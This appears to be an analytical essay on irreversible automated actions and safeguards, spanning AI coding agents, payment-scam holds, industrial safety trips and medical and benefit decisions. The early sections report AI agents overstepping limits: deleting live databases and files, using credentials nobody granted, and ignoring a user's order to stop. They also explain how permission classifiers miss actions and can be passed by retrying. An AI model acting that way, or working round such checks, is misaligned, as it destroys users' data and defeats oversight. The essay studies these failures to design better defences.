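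OpenAI's system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.5 describes a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destructive actions. OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-5.6, goes beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 does, though the absolute rates are low. A newer, more capable model can therefore be worse in this respect.

### Instructions and enforced limits

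PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. Such rules are part of the text the model receives, and they make some outputs less likely without making any impossible. Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing". A limit in the surrounding system applies whatever text the model produces. For example, Railway's API could reject a request to delete storage if the token covers only web domains.

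Earlier cases show the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, which held data on more than 1,200 executives. The project was under a declared "code and action freeze", but the agent was evidently still able to change the database. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email after it had worked well on a small test inbox. According to TechRadar, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages, even though she told it to stop.

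Suppose an instruction prevents 99 per cent of the wrongful deletions that agents would otherwise attempt. A company whose agents would attempt one a year without the instruction would lose data about once a century. A company with 1,000 times as much agent activity would lose data ten times a year, with the same instruction and the same model. Giving the agents credentials that do not permit deletion would prevent all of these losses.

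The model-based classifiers fall between an instruction and a fixed limit. Claude Code will not run a command that the classifier blocks, but the classifier is a model and can be wrong. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

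Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence it. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which protects the classifier from malicious text in files and web pages but can hide what a command will affect. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

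A classifier's decision on the same command can also vary between attempts. Cursor runs each of its test cases repeatedly, and if its classifier allows a case six times and blocks it four times, Cursor takes this as a sign that the policy is unclear. If an agent could send such a command three times, and each decision were independent, the classifier would allow it at least once 94 per cent of the time. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row, and it instructs the agent not to look for a way round a block.

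Fixed limits protect only against what their designers foresaw. A sandbox that confined GPT-5.6 to one project folder would have saved the user's other files but not the ones in that folder. A confirmation step in an API is of little use if the agent can also send the confirmation, so Crane wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or email. The software that enforces a limit can also fail. Crane cites a Cursor team member who acknowledged in December 2025 that a mode meant to keep agents from making changes had a critical bug. The experiment with paid testers suggests that text message requests would work much better than an on-screen button only if they were rare and named exactly what was about to be deleted.

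### Whether agents add a new source of error

Many engineers would call the PocketOS deletion an ordinary failure of access control. The token gave too much access, the API had no way to undo the deletion, and the backups appeared to have been deleted with the data. A tired employee or a faulty script with the same token could have done the same damage. As Abdelwahab points out, Railway's API treated the command as it would have treated one from a routine script. The other cases have conventional remedies too. GPT-5.6 could have been run in a sandbox, and the developer who lost 48,218 files could have kept a remote backup.

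This view correctly explains how the damage became possible, but not why anyone sent the command. A routine script uses only the permissions its author wrote it to use, so excess permissions can go unused for years. An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it and find those permissions. Suppose that in one session out of 10,000, an agent uses a permission nobody meant it to have. A company that runs 500 sessions a day would then have such an event about every 20 days, from a token that had never caused trouble before.

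OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is further evidence that access controls alone do not explain agents' failures. If GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 with the same permissions, the difference must come from the model. A company that gave an agent safe permissions last year may therefore have to reconsider them when it installs a new model, even if nothing else has changed.

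Abdelwahab argues that agents also have less sense than people of what a command will affect, and that after a mistake they tend to keep going, while a person stops and asks for help. He works for the company whose API deleted the data, so he has some interest in stressing the agent's part, as Crane has in stressing the suppliers'. The evidence for his second point is mixed. The agent in the September case stopped and told the developer to read its message because it had broken something, and Knight Capital's engineers made their fault worse by trying to repair it.

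Nobody has shown whether agents delete the wrong data more often than people do. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker's involvement, but Cyera sells data security, and a count of failures can't give a rate without the number of successful tasks. A fair comparison would give engineers and agents the same tasks and credentials, and count mistaken deletions per task.

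In the loss formula, the agent affects how often a failure happens, P(F), and access control affects how often a failure goes through, P(U | F, A). Tightening access is the better first step because it also protects against failures by people, scripts and every future model. But PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it, so an organisation that limits only the credentials it gives an agent will repeat PocketOS's mistake. The limits have to cover every credential the agent could find on the machine where it runs.

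## Delay and reversibility, and what they cost

PocketOS got its database back on Monday, too late for the customers who needed it on Saturday. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on what someone can restore, by when, for whom, and with how much money and effort. Back pay, for example, could not have restored the home George Eldridge lost.

Refunds for payment scams in the UK differ on all four points. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) points out that a refund does not remove distress or shame. It cites a survey in which 85 per cent of victims had long-term effects.

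The victims' banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund, so refunds mostly move the loss from the victim to the banks.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that banks closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days. Victims have 13 months to report a scam, but in 594 investment scams handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, they took about 18 months on average to do so.

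Finally, some victims get nothing. By the regulator's figures, banks refunded 88 per cent of the money lost, excluding claims they judged ineligible. Frontier Economics puts the share at 65 per cent with those claims included. The value of r, the probability of reversal in the loss formula, therefore depends on whose loss is counted. It may be around 0.65 for victims as a group, but it is closer to 0.16 for victims and banks together.

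### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, analysed when to delay irreversible choices such as clearing a forest for farming. Only keeping the forest for now leaves both choices open. If people will later learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this extra value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

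The same reasoning applies to an automated output. Suppose the output is right 90 per cent of the time. Acting on a correct output gains 10, and acting on a wrong one loses 100, which nobody can undo. Waiting costs 1 and reveals whether the output is right. The choices are then worth:

- acting now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1;
- never acting: 0;
- waiting, then acting only if the output is right: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

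If staff can undo a wrong action, limiting the total loss to 5, acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. This is better than waiting, although the system is no more accurate.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula for the value of learning before a choice. Adapted to this example, it is

E[max(act, do not act)] − max(E[act], E[do not act]).

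The first term is the average result if the organisation chooses after learning the truth, and the second is the best it can do by choosing now. If the action is irreversible, the value is 9 − 0 = 9. If staff can undo it for 5, the value is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. So a wait that costs 1 is worthwhile only if the action is irreversible. Bernanke (1980) reached a similar rule for business in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*: a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

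With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better than acting now only if a wrong action costs more than 10 to undo. If the system were right 99 per cent of the time, acting now and waiting would both be worth 8.9, even with an irreversible loss of 100. Above that accuracy, acting at once would be better unless the possible loss were also larger.

Reversal works only if somebody notices the error. If staff notice 80 per cent of wrong actions in time to undo them, and each of the rest still causes a loss of 100, acting now is worth 6.6, which is less than waiting is worth. Staff would have to notice about 95 per cent for acting now to be as good as waiting.

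Waiting may not reveal the truth either. Suppose an organisation holds every action for T minutes at a cost of 0.1 a minute, and finds errors at the rate in the simple detection model. The value of the hold is then

9 − 10 × exp(−T/20) − 0.1T.

The net benefit of a hold peaks at 3.8, at about 32 minutes. It is only 1.9 for a 10-minute hold, which misses too many errors, and 2.5 for an hour's hold, because the harm from the last half-hour of delay outweighs the benefit of catching a few more errors.

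Fisher notes that an option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, studies choices in which the decision maker can learn only by making an irreversible commitment. Employers that use HireVue are partly in this position with the candidates they reject. They could start with a small commitment by hiring a few of the people the software scored badly, just as a staged release reaches a few machines before the rest.

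The 1974 result is well established for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a database. Economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as how many shares to sell. Some earlier work suggested that, for these choices, the prospect of better information does not always favour the more flexible option. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually does, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

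People seem to follow the principle of choosing more reversible options when they expect more information, at least in the laboratory. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for this in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*. Their finding is weak evidence about organisations that can make others bear the consequences of a mistake, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

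### Holding suspicious payments

Most APP scams in the UK use a system that transfers money almost instantly. Banks normally have until the end of the next business day to complete a payment or refuse it. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extended this for suspicious payments, which a bank can now hold until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The power came into force on 30 October 2024 and has several conditions:

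- By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It must need the time to question the payer or another relevant party, and hold the payment no longer than necessary.
- It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
- It must cover any interest or charges that the payer incurs because of the delay.

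The power applies to payments in sterling within the UK that the payer initiates, so it excludes card payments and international transfers.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) says the extra time should help banks "break the spell" of the fraudster. The extra time alone would do very little. If victims of investment scams take 18 months on average to realise what has happened, they have less than a 1 per cent chance of realising within four days under the simple detection model. The hold can work only if the bank uses it to give the victim evidence they would not otherwise have had.

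The power to delay a payment does not stop a scam that the bank fails to suspect by the next day, or one whose victim the bank cannot persuade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted firms before advising them on using the power. According to its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), some replied that a payer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses.

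Delaying payments can also harm honest payers. The FCA warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Some firms worried that an online shop that had not been paid might assume the customer had cancelled and keep the goods, and then receive the payment days later.

Suppose that holding a fraudulent £5,000 payment stops the fraud half the time. If a delay costs an honest payer £20, holding the payment is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about 0.8 per cent. If the delay makes the payer miss a £1,000 gain on an investment, the threshold rises to 29 per cent. But banks have to compensate payers only for interest and charges, not missed gains. A bank that must refund fraud therefore has a reason to start holding both payments at the same level of suspicion, unless it fears losing customers.

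HM Treasury expected the power to produce a net benefit of about £115 million over ten years (range £38.5 million to £231 million). There is little evidence yet on whether it will. Frontier Economics' evaluation covered the refund rules and the publication of data on banks' performance, but not the power. It found the value of APP scams was about 21 per cent lower after refunds became compulsory. One firm reported losses around 50 per cent below its forecast after it began holding risky payments, but it had also introduced new detection models, clearer warnings and customer education, so the effect of the holds alone is unknown.

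### Deletions, backups, approvals and limits

With delayed deletion, a system hides data at once but erases it only days or weeks later. Staff can recover wrongly deleted data if somebody notices it is missing before it is erased. Suppose staff look for a certain kind of record every 30 days on average. In the simple detection model, a 7-day delay would let them recover 21 per cent of wrongly deleted records, a 30-day delay 63 per cent and a 90-day delay 95 per cent. Storage is often cheap, but a long delay also keeps personal data that someone may have had good reason to delete.

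Delayed deletion does not help if a program overwrites a record with wrong values, because nothing has been deleted. It also fails if the program can erase the hidden copies. In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly destroyed the stored versions of a developer's files.

A separate backup protects against both deletion and overwriting, but restoring from it loses whatever changed after the last copy. With nightly copies, that is half a day's work on average. A backup also restores only the organisation's own records. It cannot recall sent emails or correct wrong data that other institutions have already received.

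Staff can't know how reversible a deletion is until they have practised restoring the data. A test restore shows which copies they can reach, how old those copies are and how long restoring them takes. If Crane had run one before April 2026, he would probably have learnt that the best copy he could restore without his hosting provider was three months old.

Requiring two people to approve an action stops a mistake or a dishonest act by one of them. It doesn't stop errors that mislead both, so the second approver should have separate evidence. For a deletion, the second approver could be someone who uses the data rather than a colleague looking at the same screen. Emergency stops should need only one person. An engineer at Knight Capital who wanted to disconnect the router, for example, should not have had to find a colleague first.

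Limits on size and rate work even if nobody recognises the error. In the September case, a limit of 100 deletions a minute would have kept the loss in the first two minutes to about 200 files instead of 48,218, and given the developer time to notice. A limit on the number of commands would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which deleted an entire database with one command, but a limit on the amount of data a command could delete would have.

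Limits also miss small errors that continue for a long time. The software that unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments in Australia cancelled about 36 a month, which is probably too few to exceed any practical limit. Organisations can combine several of these safeguards, but they may all fail together if the same credentials can delete the data, erase the backups and raise the limits.

### Actions that should not wait for approval

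Delaying an action sometimes makes the outcome worse. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so a system that brakes at once will avoid the pedestrian. If the system must first wait one second for the driver's approval, the car travels almost 14 metres before it begins to slow and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

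An airbag has even less time because it must inflate within a few hundredths of a second. Emergency shutdowns in plants usually allow more time, but operators may not use it. At both Texas City and Buncefield, coupling a high liquid level more tightly to a shutdown would have prevented the explosion.

Automatic braking and a nuclear launch both leave a person very little time to decide, but a mistaken stop normally does far less harm than a mistaken launch. Engineers therefore try to design safety systems so that the automatic action puts the process in a safe state, where it can stay without causing harm. Many also arrange for a failure to have the same result. For example, a fuel valve that needs power to stay open will spring shut in a power cut, and staff can reopen it once they know nothing is wrong.

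### False trips and missed trips

Engineers call such an automatic protective action a trip. A false trip happens when there is no danger, and a missed trip is a failure to act when there is. A trip can also come at the wrong time. Leveson and a colleague developed a method of hazard analysis that *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts to AI systems. For each command, an analyst considers how harm could follow from giving it, not giving it or giving it at the wrong time.

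Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false trip and M the cost of a missed one. If a trip prevents the harm completely and costs little when the danger is real, the system should trip when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

Suppose a false trip costs a plant £1 million in lost production, and failing to trip when there is danger costs £1 billion. The system should then trip whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1 per cent. Of the trips made right at that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 would be false, even though the designers had set it correctly. The share of false trips is therefore a poor measure of whether a safety system is well designed.

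False trips can still make a plant less safe. Staff who have seen hundreds of them may switch the system off, and then every real danger produces a missed trip. Restarting the plant after a trip is also risky, as Amoco's records showed. False trips can also injure people. An airbag that inflates by mistake can make a driver lose control, and a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. A designer who counts only lost production or repair costs will set the threshold too low.

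### When the automatic action creates a new danger

An automatic safety action contributed to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, operators were restarting a unit after a short stop to replace its catalyst, pellets that speed up the chemical reaction. They warmed the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the pellets and produced gas, raising the pressure.

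Liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its maximum level. The automatic protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burned off the plant's waste gas. This was sensible, since liquid in a flare line had led to the explosion at Milford Haven. But at Moerdijk the closed outlet also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working nearby.

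The safety devices worked as designed. Closing the outlet kept liquid out of the flare but let pressure build in the reactor. The heating also had to stop, but no automatic trip stopped it because Shell had configured the control system for normal operation, not startup. The operators had a manual trip but did not use it. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a startup and did not know how fast the temperature was rising.

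They also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. A state that was safe when engineers designed a trip can therefore become dangerous even if the trip itself doesn't change.

An automatic stop can also affect connected equipment. Leveson discusses a fertiliser plant where experts carried out a hazard and operability study and recommended 436 actions, but did not identify the need to cut off a gas supply when one unit, the methanator, tripped. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire after the plant started operating. For each trip, designers therefore need to work out what will keep flowing, heating or reacting elsewhere.

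Some systems have no safe state they can reach quickly. An aircraft in flight cannot stop while its crew investigates an alarm, and a driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Even a trading halt leaves a firm holding whatever it has already bought. In such cases, designers can only choose the least dangerous state, such as flying level or moving slowly to the side of the road.

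### When waiting does irreversible harm

The theory of waiting does not always favour delay. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where governments might wait until scientists know more before spending money they could not recover. But the planet continues to warm in the meantime, and that may also be irreversible. The calculation has to include the expected damage from waiting.

The same is true of late medical treatment. Rismani and colleagues analyse a Dutch algorithm, still in development, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary course of antibiotics does 2 units of harm and late treatment does 100. By the formula for trips, doctors should start treatment if the chance of sepsis is above 2 per cent. They can take a blood sample first and stop the antibiotics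 if the result is negative. If a hospital made them wait for the result to avoid false alarms, it would be delaying the action that is easier to reverse.

When benefit agencies suspect that someone is not entitled to a payment, they face a similar choice between continuing it and suspending it while they check.

Suppose a check takes four weeks, the agency would pay A$1,500 in that time, and its suspicions are right 70 per cent of the time. If it keeps paying and never recovers the money, it loses an average of A$1,050 per case. If it suspends payments during the check, the 30 per cent who are entitled to the money go without it. Suspension does more harm than it saves if four weeks without income harms each of them by more than A$3,500 on average. The harm will be far greater for someone who loses a home and may be much smaller for someone with savings. If the agency can later recover half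 of the overpayments, the threshold falls to A$1,750.
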